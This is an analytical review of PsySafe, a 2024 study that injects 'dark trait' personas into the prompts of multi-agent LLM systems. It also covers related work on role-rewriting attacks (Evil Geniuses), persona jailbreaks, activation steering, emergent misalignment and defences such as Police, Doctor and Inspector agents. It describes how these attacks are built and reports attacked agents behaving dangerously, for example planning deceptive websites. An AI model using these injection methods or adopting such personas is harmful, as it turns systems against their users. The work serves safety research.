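# The reception of PsySafe and its place in research on multi-agent AI safety

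## What did PsySafe do, and what did it find?

A large language model produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and often tools, and that acts over several steps. For example, it might look something up, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 safety tests, describes an agent as a model that reasons and plans, together with a memory and the means to take in information and act. An agent's system prompt is the set of standing instructions that define its role before any conversation starts. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages to complete a task. Often one agent writes a plan and another carries it out.

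Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. With a single model, a jailbreak either works or fails. In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a harmful reply can influence the other agents, or the next agent can refuse to act on it.

In *PsySafe* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set out to attack multi-agent AI systems, measure the damage and repair it. The nine authors worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Dalian University of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China. They released the paper in January 2024 and published it that August at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. Their central claim is that agents' "dark psychological states" are a significant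 threat to safety. In practice, the researchers wrote a description of a dark state into an agent's input, then looked for signs of it in the agent's answers to a personality questionnaire made for people.

### The attack

PsySafe drew on research that divides human moral concern into six dimensions, and used the negative side of each to write a character sketch. The character harms others without empathy, cheats, betrays its group, scorns authority, has no respect for life or bodily purity, and wants to control people. PsySafe calls adding this sketch to a model's prompt "dark traits injection." Because the sketch is only text in the prompt, the method requires no retraining or access to the model's internals.

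Two more pieces of text accompany the character sketch. An "inducement instruction" tells the agent to take on the character completely and to open each reply with a set phrase committing to the role. For inherently dangerous tasks, PsySafe also adds a few lines of invented dialogue that hide the request inside an ongoing conversation. PsySafe's headline numbers come from using these texts together, so they don't isolate the effect of the character sketch.

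The human-input attack sends the package with the user's message. The traits attack puts it in the system prompt, next to the agent's ordinary job description, and the combined attack does both. Anyone who can type a message can try the human-input attack, but the traits attack requires the ability to edit system prompts, and someone who can do that already controls a good part of the system.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on four frameworks for building agent systems. In Camel, one agent specifies the task, and then an "AI user" instructs an "AI assistant". In their AutoGen set-up, a planner and an assistant took turns speaking. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five roles, and the researchers judged the documents that the first three roles produced. They used two agents from AutoGPT, one to set goals and one to reason and act on them. Camel and AutoGen ran for three rounds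 of conversation, while MetaGPT and AutoGPT ran for one.

The agents worked through 859 tasks. Of these, 200 were harmless, half of them general instructions and half coding jobs. The other 659 came from two existing collections of dangerous requests, which the researchers sorted into 13 categories. Malware is the largest category, with 91 tasks, but 156 tasks concern legal opinions, health, personal finance, lobbying or government decisions, where a reply need not be dangerous. The harmless tasks are the more unusual part of the test. One was to create a platform where historians could share animations. Under attack, the planner proposed a site that would only pretend to protect its users' privacy. The assistant refused to help, and the two agents exchanged polite refusals for the rest of the conversation.

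### Measuring danger

Should that conversation count as a failure? PsySafe has two rates, and they give different answers. The process danger rate is the share of tasks in which at least one agent behaves dangerously. The joint danger rate is the share of tasks in which every agent behaves dangerously in a given round. Write f(p, r, i) = 1 if agent i's behaviour on task p in round r is dangerous, and 0 if it is safe. For a set of |P| tasks:

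PDR(r) = (1/|P|) · Σₚ maxᵢ f(p, r, i)

JDR(r) = (1/|P|) · Σₚ minᵢ f(p, r, i)

The maximum is 1 if any agent misbehaves, and the minimum is 1 only if all of them do. The formula for process danger applies to a single round, but PsySafe reports one figure per condition, which is consistent with its description of process danger as danger anywhere in the interaction.

Suppose two agents perform four tasks, with outcomes (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), where 1 means that an agent behaved dangerously. At least one agent behaved dangerously in three of the four tasks, so the process danger rate is 75%. Both agents did so only in the first task, so the joint danger rate is 25%.

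Adding a third agent, if the first two behave as before, can only raise the process rate or leave it unchanged, and can only lower the joint rate or leave it unchanged. If each agent misbehaved half the time, independently of the others, the process rate would be 75% with two agents, 87.5% with three and about 97% with five, while the joint rate would be 25%, 12.5% and about 3%. (For N agents that each misbehave with probability q, the rates are 1 − (1 − q)^N and q^N.) These figures are only an illustration, because real agents read one another's messages and are not independent. Extra rounds also give process danger more chances to appear. Two AutoGen agents over three rounds produce six replies, while the MetaGPT test judged three and the AutoGPT test two. A ranking of the frameworks by these rates therefore reflects the number of agents and rounds in each test as well as the frameworks'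 safety.

PsySafe used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both to power the agents in its main experiments and to classify each reply as dangerous or safe. As a check, one person with a bachelor's degree rated conversations from the combined attack. On harmless tasks, the human rater put third-round joint danger at 48.3%, compared with the model's 45.0%, and both put process danger at 100%. These totals are close, but the two could still have disagreed about particular replies. The person also rated only attacked conversations, so the check gives no estimate of the model's false-alarm rate on ordinary ones.

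The psychological measure is an adapted version of the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire for the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Its items cover traits such as manipulation, lack of remorse and a wish for admiration. The agent answers each item with "not me" (1 point), "describes me somewhat" (5) or "definitely me" (9), and gives its reasons. Totals range from 12 to 108, with higher scores indicating darker traits. Agents that had not been attacked averaged roughly 30, equivalent to answering "somewhat" to four or five items and "not me" to the rest. Higher scores tended to go with dangerous behaviour, though PsySafe acknowledges that agents with safe scores sometimes behaved dangerously too.

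### Results

The table gives the results on harmless tasks, with GPT-3.5 behind every agent.

| Framework | Agents judged, rounds | Process danger, no attack | Process danger, combined attack | Joint danger, first round, combined attack | Joint danger, third round, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 3 agents, 3 rounds | 5.6% | 98.0% | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| AutoGen | 2 agents, 3 rounds | 2.0% | 100% | 51.0% | 41.3% |
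| MetaGPT | 3 agents, 1 round | 0.0% | 57.0% | 2.1% | – |
| AutoGPT | 2 agents, 1 round | 0.0% | 94.9% | 66.8% | – |

In AutoGen, the attack raised the share of tasks with at least one dangerous reply (process danger) from 2.0% to 100%. It also raised the share in which both agents behaved dangerously in the third and final round (joint danger) from 0% to 41.3%.

MetaGPT resisted attack much better, especially when the attack came only through the user's message and process danger reached 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues credit the way its agents alternate between reasoning and acting. The short run may have helped, but it cannot fully explain the result, because AutoGPT also ran for one round, with fewer agents, and reached 94.9% under the combined attack. The researchers also judged MetaGPT on planning documents, but judged the other frameworks on conversations. No experiment in the paper separates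 these explanations. On dangerous tasks, MetaGPT's process danger rose to 80.8%.

In AutoGen, the combined attack led to third-round joint danger of only 7.5% on openly dangerous tasks, compared with 41.3% on harmless ones. PsySafe attributes this to the model's safety training, which a blatant request triggers but a request for a website does not. Making the attack heavier by adding the injected text to AutoGen's system prompts lowered first-round joint danger on dangerous tasks from 25.5% to 13.6%.

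Li and colleagues summarise PsySafe as finding process danger of 98–100% even on safe tasks, which is right for Camel and AutoGen but not for the other two frameworks. They also take the result to show that unattacked agents follow a compromised agent's lead, which is harder to establish. Under the combined attack, Camel's agents all had similar, high questionnaire scores (a mean of 76.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3 between agents), as one would expect if the injected text had reached them all. The human-input attack on Camel is a better test of spread, since the AI user and the AI assistant never see the attacker's message directly. Under that attack, process danger, which counts dangerous behaviour anywhere in the conversation, reached 94.9% on harmless tasks, but third-round joint danger, which requires the whole group to behave dangerously, was only 2.6%.

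Joint danger also tended to fall as conversations went on, from 51.0% to 41.3% in AutoGen and from 40.3% to 28.1% in Camel. PsySafe attributes this to self-reflection, in which dangerous content builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers their safety training. Some agents in the transcripts do change course and refuse, but the injected text may also lose influence as newer messages accumulate. Repeating the human-input attack after every turn gave a third-round joint danger of 53.3% on harmless tasks, compared with 15.0% without repetition, which favours the second explanation. On dangerous tasks, the figures were 0.0% with repetition and 2.6% without, which fits self-reflection better. Both effects may well occur.

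Joint danger did not fall over the rounds for every model. The researchers ran the combined attack on ten models, using AutoGen and a subset of 125 tasks, 60 of them harmless. With Vicuna-13b, an open model, joint danger on harmless tasks rose from 76.6% in the first round to 90.0% in the third. With GPT-4 Turbo, process danger was 83.3%, but there was no round in which both agents misbehaved on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger open models are riskier because they follow the dark character more faithfully. The results for the three sizes of Llama 2 support this on harmless tasks, where process danger rose with size from 35.0% to 63.3% to 93.3%. On dangerous tasks, however, the largest had the lowest rate.

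### The defences

The researchers tested their defences on the same 125 tasks, against the combined attack on AutoGen with GPT-3.5.

| Defence | Process danger, harmless tasks | Third-round joint danger, harmless tasks | Process danger, dangerous tasks | Third-round joint danger, dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4 as input filter | 83.3% | 38.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
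| Llama Guard as input filter | 98.3% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Police agent | 100% | 15.0% | 98.4% | 4.6% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% |

An input filter reads the user's message and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The filters did poorly on harmless tasks. GPT-4 caught 16.7% of the attacks, and Llama Guard, a model built for this kind of screening, caught 1.6%. On dangerous tasks GPT-4 caught 95.0%, but adding a short jailbreak aimed at the filter reduced detection to 6.2%.

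The Police agent joins the conversation, checks what the other agents have written and corrects it. It cut third-round joint danger on harmless tasks from 45% to 15%. Process danger stayed at 100% because the Police agent can only object to a dangerous reply after an agent has produced one.

The Doctor agent works before the other agents act. Zhang and colleagues call it the "offline" defence in their code repository, and the Police the "online" one. Each agent first takes the questionnaire. If its score is too high, the Doctor receives its answers and system prompt, then rewrites the prompt. The Doctor keeps the job description, turns negative traits into positive ones and adds more positive traits. The agent repeats this cycle until it passes the test. Process danger on harmless tasks fell from 100% to 21.6%, and joint danger fell to zero.

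This is by far the best result among the defences, but the Doctor is less of a psychological cure than its name suggests. Half of the combined attack is a description injected into the system prompt, and the Doctor removes it directly by rewriting that prompt.

Removing the attack from the system prompt does not fully explain the improvement, because a copy remains in the user's message, and that attack alone produced 100% process danger on the same harmless tasks. The positive character that the Doctor writes into the prompt must therefore partly counteract the user's message. The paper does not test whether a fixed paragraph about kindness and honesty, given to every agent with no test and no Doctor, would work as well. Its defence results also don't show how well the treated agents still did their jobs.

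The questionnaire's role in the procedure is doubtful for another reason. The pass mark is 20, which allows at most two "somewhat" answers. Unattacked agents average about 30, so a typical healthy agent would also fail and be treated. The test therefore hardly separates corrupted agents from ordinary ones, and the procedure comes close to rewriting every agent's instructions. The scores reported after treatment, 44.2 on harmless tasks and 41.2 on dangerous ones, are also too high to pass. Perhaps the researchers measured them after the user's message, which contains its own copy of the attack, had entered the conversation.

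### The age of the results

These results come from 2023 models, which are well behind those in use in late 2026. Researchers can no longer repeat the main experiments exactly through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for the GPT-3.5 version that both played the agents and judged them, and 23 October 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The open models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, remain available, so anyone can still check their results.

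Nobody appears to have published a rerun of PsySafe on models from 2025 or 2026, so how a current model would respond to its attack is an open question. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety tests, but PsySafe was not one of the four. The nearest recent work is *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*, a 2026 study of agents in simulated workplaces that uses social pressure instead of an injected personality. It reports that models formed coalitions and took credit for others' work without any coercive instruction, and that the same model refused to coerce under a prompt that stressed ethics but went along under a deferential one.

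## Is it the personality, the role or the instruction that makes agents misbehave?

Zhang and colleagues attribute agents' dangerous behaviour to their dark psychology, but the attack combines an immoral character with an order to stay in it, often inside the description of the agent's role. Any of these could cause the behaviour. Testing agents' personalities with a questionnaire might be a useful safeguard if the character is the cause, but if a plain order works just as well, the questionnaire is only an indirect way to detect that someone has tampered with a prompt.

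In November 2023, two months before PsySafe, a group led from Tsinghua University tried to corrupt agents through their roles. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked some of the same frameworks as PsySafe, with the same family of models. PsySafe's introduction cites a 2023 paper by Tian and co-authors on the misuse of agents, almost certainly this one, but PsySafe's main experiments do not include the Evil Geniuses attack.

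### Rewriting the role

Evil Geniuses is itself a small multi-agent system. A writer agent rewrites the description of an existing role so that it permits harmful conduct but still resembles the original. A reviewer agent checks that the new version suits the job, because agents whose roles no longer make sense may stop working together. A tester agent tries the new role on a harmful question. If either check fails, the writer uses the feedback to try again, until both succeed or a preset number of rounds runs out.

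The loop can rewrite the description of the whole system (a system-level attack) or the roles of individual agents (an agent-level attack). Tian and colleagues worked mostly with ChatDev, a simulated software company of seven agents. They took their questions from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and from a smaller set that they filtered and extended. Every request was harmful, so the study did not test agents on harmless tasks, as PsySafe did.

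The study counted an attack as successful by three standards: the system did not refuse, its answer was partly harmful, or its answer set out the harmful behaviour in full. The success rate varied greatly with the standard. Under the system-level attack, ChatDev failed to refuse 97.22% of the requests in the smaller set but gave fully harmful answers to only 43.06%. Under the agent-level attack, the figures were 93.06% and 27.78%.

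The reviewer mattered more for a group than for a single model. Without it, the non-refusal rate under the agent-level attack fell from 93.06% to 76.39% for ChatDev and from 68.06% to 61.11% for GPT-4 on its own. This fits the idea that a corrupted role must still be workable for the rest of the team to continue.

### Do more agents mean more danger?

Tian and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. They base this on a fixed attack template, adapted to each framework, rather than on the writer–reviewer–tester loop.

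| System | Agents | Not refused, AdvBench | Not refused, smaller set | Fully harmful, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 95.19% | 88.89% | 15.28% |
| Camel, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 96.92% | 94.44% | 29.17% |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 97.31% | 98.61% | 31.94% |
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 100% | 98.61% | 40.28% |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 56.15% | 61.11% | 20.83% |
| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 7 | 81.92% | 87.50% | 38.89% |

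The rates rise with the number of agents, except for partly harmful answers, which fell from 41.67% for GPT-3.5 alone to 34.72% for Camel. But each row with a different number of agents also uses a different framework, with its own prompts, division of labour and kind of output. The percentages are also consistent with a set of 72 questions. If that is the size of the set, MetaGPT and ChatDev differ by only six fully harmful answers.

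The comparison between single agents and groups is also uneven, because an attack had five conversational steps in which to succeed against a single agent and ten against a group. Over five steps, attacks on GPT-4 alone failed for 43.85% of the AdvBench requests. If every five steps gave an attack the same independent chance of success, attacks over ten steps would fail for 0.4385², or about 19%, of requests and succeed for 80.8%. The actual success rate against ChatDev with GPT-4 was 81.92%.

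The same calculation comes close to ChatDev's results on the smaller set. It predicts 98.8% non-refusal for GPT-3.5 and 84.9% for GPT-4, compared with ChatDev's 98.61% and 87.50%. For fully harmful answers with GPT-4, it predicts 37.3%, and ChatDev reached 38.89%. ChatDev clearly exceeded the prediction only for fully harmful answers with GPT-3.5, reaching 40.28% compared with a predicted 28.2%. ChatDev is designed to produce finished programs and documents, which may be why its answers were more complete.

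This means the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra agents from the effect of extra attempts. It doesn't prove that extra time caused the difference, because real steps are not independent. A better test would add agents to a single framework and give every version the same number of steps.

The results for individual roles are more informative. When the attack changed only the chief product officer's role, ChatDev failed to refuse 80.56% of requests. The figure was 75.00% for the chief executive, 68.06% for the chief technology officer, 6.94% for the programmer and 0% for the code reviewer. Tian and colleagues attribute this to rank, since senior agents direct junior ones, and describe influence as proportional to an agent's level. But the figure was higher for the chief product officer than for the chief executive, which doesn't fit that very well.

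Timing explains the pattern at least as well as rank does. ChatDev's agents work in sequence, as the researchers acknowledge, and attacks on its successive stages gave non-refusal rates of 90.28% for design, 73.61% for coding, and 0% for both testing and documentation. By the time the code reviewer speaks, the other agents have decided what to build. Rank and timing go together in ChatDev, so separating their effects would require a system in which a senior agent speaks last. Either way, corrupting an agent's role was not enough to corrupt the system's output, because the effect also depended on where in the process that agent worked.

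### A domino effect, or a group that recovers?

The two studies disagree most about what happens after the first agent gives way.

| | Evil Geniuses | PsySafe |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | The description of the system or of an agent's role | The agents' described character, through the system prompt, the user's message or both |
| Tasks | Harmful requests only | Harmless and harmful requests |
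| What the researchers count | Whether the system refuses, and how harmful its answer is | Whether any agent, or every agent in a round, behaves dangerously |
| Account of spread | A "domino effect" in which one jailbroken agent sets off the others | Joint danger that usually falls over the rounds |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers count successful attacks. Tian and colleagues gave an attack up to ten steps to succeed, so a group that complied at the third step and refused at the fourth would presumably still count as a success. Their rate therefore resembles PsySafe's process danger rate, which was also close to 100% in several frameworks, and it would miss recoveries that the joint danger rate can show. Their evidence for the domino effect is the role results and an illustrated conversation from ChatDev's design stage. They do not report how many agents changed their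 behaviour after the first one did.

To show contagion, researchers need to compare how a clean agent behaves next to a corrupted agent and next to another clean one. PsySafe's combined attack rules out this comparison because it contaminates the agents directly. The system-level attack in Evil Geniuses has the same weakness because it changes a description that covers the whole company.

The attacks on single ChatDev roles show that one corrupted agent, if it acts early, can lead the whole system to a harmful result. They don't establish whether the later agents took on its values or simply carried out the work passed to them.

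The questionnaire scores from PsySafe's human-input attack on Camel, which reached only one agent directly, are evidence against contagion. On harmless tasks, the three agents averaged 41.10, with a standard deviation of 22.65. One agent at about 67 and two at about 28, roughly the normal level, would produce this spread. Zhang and colleagues note that this attack mainly contaminates the "first" agent, which is consistent with the low joint danger they found.

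### The character and the order to stay in it

The best evidence on personality and instruction comes from PsySafe's own ablation, which removed one part of the attack at a time. It used AutoGen with GPT-3.5 on the subset of 60 harmless tasks. The invented dialogue that hides dangerous requests plays no part in harmless tasks, so the remaining parts are the dark character and the order to take it on completely. The first row below comes from the main experiment, which used 200 tasks.

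| Text given to the agents | Process danger | Joint danger, first round | Joint danger, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Order only | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dark character only | 85.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Both | 100% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The order alone had almost no effect, as 3.3% is only two tasks out of 60. With the character alone, at least one agent behaved dangerously in 51 of the 60 tasks, but the two agents almost never did so in the same round. The collective behaviour that PsySafe emphasises appeared only when the character and the order were combined. The character seems to supply the harmful content, and the order seems to make the agents stick to it when another agent objects or the conversation moves on.

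Zhang and colleagues also tried a popular jailbreak from a public collection. It produced no dangerous behaviour on harmless tasks, which isn't surprising, since a harmless request gives the model nothing to refuse. On dangerous tasks, the jailbreak led to process danger of 40.0%, about the same as PsySafe's attack without the character (38.5%) and far below the full attack (98.4%). The character therefore mattered on dangerous tasks too. Hiding the request also helped the attack on these tasks, since third-round joint danger fell from 21.5% to 9.2% without the invented dialogue.

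This shows only in a weak sense that personality is the cause. Harmful conduct defines PsySafe's character, so describing it is almost the same as telling the agent what to do. The experiment has no version that orders the agents to include something harmful in every answer without describing a character. If that version also produced danger in 85% of tasks, the personality would add nothing. Another useful comparison would be a vivid but harmless character with the same order to stay in role.

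### Dark personas by prompt, by steering and by training

Persona-based jailbreaks predate PsySafe and have since become a separate line of research. Later studies have compared different ways of giving a model a character, and three from 2026 deal specifically with dark personalities. None of the three cites PsySafe, and all of them test single models instead of groups of agents, so they address the same question without extending PsySafe's work.

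In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 25 personas from the Big Five, the standard model of human personality, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Four of the personas represent the Dark Triad, singly or combined. The researchers put about 380 harmful requests to four open models and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

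Dark personas in the system prompt made models more dangerous than neutral ones did, but personas that weren't immoral also weakened the models' safeguards. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 3.3% with a neutral assistant, 27.6% with a psychopathic persona and 41.4% with a careless and disorganised one. On Gemma-3-27B, a "calm authority" persona, who is conscientious, agreeable and relaxed, reached 47.8%, close to the psychopath's 53.3%.

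The Machiavellian and narcissist personas come close to separating the effect of personality from that of wording, because they have identical settings on all five traits and differ only in how the prompt presents them. The narcissist was more dangerous on Llama (35.0% against 23.5%), but the Machiavellian was more dangerous on Gemma (51.3% against 39.9%). If the trait profile alone determined behaviour, the two should have matched on each model.

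Li, Yang and colleagues also induced the personas by activation steering. Instead of telling the model in text to play a part, this method adds a chosen pattern to its activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing. The conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest on Llama when prompted (3.7%), but under steering it became the most dangerous (81.8%), ahead of the Dark Triad composite (66.2%). The researchers think this is partly because, in Llama, the pattern for conscientiousness points away from the pattern for refusing.

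Some of the rise on Llama may come from the disturbance that steering causes, and the results can't rule this out because they include no neutral persona under steering. On a reasoning model, which the researchers steered four times as strongly, even the neutral persona gave a success rate of 28.8%. However, the reversal on Llama persisted at a quarter of the usual strength, so disturbance probably doesn't fully explain it. The reversal did not appear on Gemma, where steering gave about the same rate for every persona, between 9.5% and 11.7%.

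Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, gave a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, a dark persona in two ways, by prompting it and by steering its internal features. They scored its choices from 1 to 5, with 5 the darkest, in twelve everyday situations, such as whether to claim credit for a team's work. The unmodified model averaged 1.38. Steering with three features linked to manipulation, rule-breaking and freedom from consequences raised the average to 2.15, and a short Machiavellian system prompt raised it to 4.83. The prompt had a much larger effect than steering, at least at the steering strengths they tried.

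They also report that steering made the model more exploitative but no more deceptive, and suggest that safety training may protect honesty especially well. The prompt result fits poorly with that suggestion. The prompted character averaged 4.83 over twelve items, a total of 58 out of 60. That total would be impossible if either of the two deception items had stayed at its original score of 1, so the character did choose deception. A separate lying game showed no change under any condition, but the model recommended the same option even after the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the game is a poor test of its willingness to lie.

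Training can also induce a dark persona. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) seven base models on answered items from human personality questionnaires. The smallest training set had 36 items. The researchers made eight versions of each base model, four trained on the darkest possible answers and four on the opposite answers, which gave them 56 models to test.

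In moral dilemmas where no major ethical theory would justify harm, models trained on the combined dark set endorsed it 44.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the base models. Given three opportunities to lie for gain, they lied 1.44 times on average, up from 1.03. The training was not fully specific to the trait it targeted, since models trained to be psychopathic scored higher on Machiavellianism (3.96 out of 5) than on psychopathy (3.58).

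This design doesn't fully separate training from instruction either. Lulla and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models that they simulated personality profiles and should show the associated behaviour. The prompt can't fully explain the results, because models trained on the opposite answers shifted in the opposite direction on the personality test. But it may still have encouraged the models to carry their trained answers over into the dilemmas.

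### What happens inside the model

PsySafe does not explain how the injected character takes effect, which Zhang and colleagues list among its limitations. Later research on model internals has suggested an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described "persona vectors", activation patterns that correspond to particular character traits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published the same year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied why a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

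Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a tool that breaks a model's activations into millions of features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, then steered the model with each of the most promising ones. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the models that had been through the harmful training. In the text that models learn from, this feature is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters.

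This feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, which links it to PsySafe. Prompting and training may therefore bring out the same villainous persona, one the model had already learned from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support the idea that the persona comes from human writing. In four open models, they traced such features to recurring stories of villains and domination, and steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

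The model's default character also matters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens some features, and that strengthening some of them again restores good behaviour. In sample replies from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), steering Gemma 2 towards its default assistant character made it drop a sadistic persona set by the prompt.

On this view, an injected character competes with the assistant persona, and whatever strengthens the character can make it prevail. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), an evil persona prompt alone led to no compliance with harmful requests, because the model refused the role. Adding steering that amplifies whichever persona is active raised compliance to 95%, compared with 45% for the same steering on the ordinary assistant. PsySafe's ablation shows a similar pattern,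 with the order to stay in character as the amplifier, but nobody appears to have looked for these features in agents under PsySafe's attack.

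## What did later research on multi-agent safety take from PsySafe?

Most later papers that cite PsySafe mention it once, in a list of earlier attacks. A 2025 study of faulty agents adapted one of PsySafe's defences and criticised what it had measured, and a 2026 study ran PsySafe's attack on newer models. No later study appears to have reused its 859 tasks or its two danger rates. Much of the research in the field shifted from the character of individual agents to the connections between them.

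### Notices and passing citations

Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, gave PsySafe early coverage in February 2024. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, included a paragraph on the paper alongside four other Chinese papers from the same 20 days. Concordia AI mentioned the dangerous tasks, such as developing a computer virus, but not the harmless ones. It also described process danger as cases where only one agent misbehaved, although the process danger rate includes tasks on which all the agents do.

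Some later papers cite PsySafe inaccurately or only in passing. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists PsySafe among attacks on agents' memory, although PsySafe works through prompts and does not tamper with a memory store. *DialogGuard* (2025), which uses several agents to judge whether a chatbot's replies could harm vulnerable people, describes PsySafe accurately in one sentence but takes its risk categories from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

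The survey by Li and colleagues describes PsySafe at more length, as one of nine safety tests for multi-agent systems. It attributes the failure of PsySafe's input filters to danger that emerges in the agents' dialogue rather than in the initial prompt. But the user's message that the filters read contained the attack itself, and GPT-4 caught most of the attacks that came with a dangerous request.

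Nobody else has used PsySafe's dataset, which is not unusual in this field. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes the field's tests as a "fragmented, largely single-use benchmark ecosystem". Li and colleagues also point to a gap in six of the nine multi-agent tests, which measure only safety and not whether the agents still do their jobs.

### Faulty agents and ordinary work

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2025) similarly criticizes PsySafe and Evil Geniuses for not examining how a bad agent affects ordinary work such as programming or translation. The criticism is fair, because although PsySafe gave its agents 100 coding jobs, it judged only whether their replies were dangerous, so code that didn't work could still count as safe.

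Huang and colleagues used two methods to make one agent at a time faulty. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role so that it keeps its normal function but makes errors that are hard to notice. They compare AutoTransform to Evil Geniuses. AutoInject doesn't change the agent but alters its messages on the way to the others, by default putting errors into 20% of the lines or sentences. This lets the researchers control the number and type of errors, which they can't do by asking an agent to make mistakes.

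They tested six systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging which of two texts is better. They sorted the systems into three structures, which they say align with PsySafe's categories. The names can confuse anyone comparing the papers, because the structure PsySafe calls "hierarchical" is called "linear" here.

| Structure in Huang and colleagues | How agents communicate | PsySafe's category | Average drop in performance |
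|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent above others who also talk to each other | Hierarchical and joint combined | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | Joint | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | Hierarchical | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, without explaining the difference.) But the paper tested only two systems for each structure. In the linear and flat groups, one of the two did only programming, so each group's results on other tasks come from a single system.

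It is also unclear whether the hierarchy itself helped. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a senior agent that sees several versions of the same answer. But in one of the hierarchical systems, two debaters argue before a judge and only one debater was faulty, while a linear system with a faulty programmer has no second programmer. Having a second agent for the same job may matter more than having a senior agent. A fair test would add a second programmer to the linear system.

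The result for linear systems is compatible with PsySafe's because the two studies measure different things. Linear systems include MetaGPT, which had the lowest process danger of PsySafe's four frameworks on harmless tasks under the combined attack, but a system that is hard to corrupt can still be easy to sabotage. Safety training may help a model refuse to plan a deceptive website, but it doesn't particularly help the next agent in line notice that a loop starts at 1 instead of 0.

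A faulty agent harmed programming most, with an average drop of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for judging texts and 4.7% for translation. Errors in what the code did caused more damage than errors in its syntax, which other agents spotted more easily. All six systems accepted bad code when it included a false comment that someone had already fixed the bug. In some cases, an inserted error improved the result because it prompted another agent to ask for corrections, and the revision also removed an earlier mistake.

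A later finding may help explain why joint danger in PsySafe tended to fall over successive rounds. GPT-3.5 agents whose roles AutoTransform had rewritten gradually lost track of the instruction to make errors, and corrected them when other agents asked. GPT-4o agents, which follow instructions better, kept making errors, and the average performance drop grew from 11.4% to 18.2%. This supports the view that joint danger fell partly because the injected text lost its influence on an older model, and not only because the agents reflected on what they had done.

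### From the Police agent to the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger extends every agent's role so that the agent can question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, checks them and corrects errors. They say they drew inspiration for the Inspector from PsySafe's Police agent, which makes it the clearest case of a later work building on PsySafe.

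The Police agent objects to what other agents have already written, while the Inspector can correct a message before the next agent reads it. The table shows the Inspector's effect on Self-collaboration, a linear system of an analyst, a programmer and a tester. The scores are the percentage of programming problems solved.

| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
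| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role (AutoTransform) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Faulty messages (AutoInject) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both defences, the system recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost to a faulty role, or 96.4%. The top row shows that the defences barely lowered the score when no agent was faulty. PsySafe gives no equivalent figure for the Police or the Doctor.

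The Inspector has an obvious weakness. It reads and can rewrite every message, so an attacker who corrupted it would control the whole conversation. Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, recommends the Challenger and the Inspector against malicious agents but credits them to Mao and colleagues rather than to Huang and colleagues.

### PsySafe's attack on newer models

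In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used dark traits injection as a baseline for their own attacks. They ran this PsySafe attack on models from 2025, which partly shows how newer models respond to it, but they did not repeat PsySafe's experiments.

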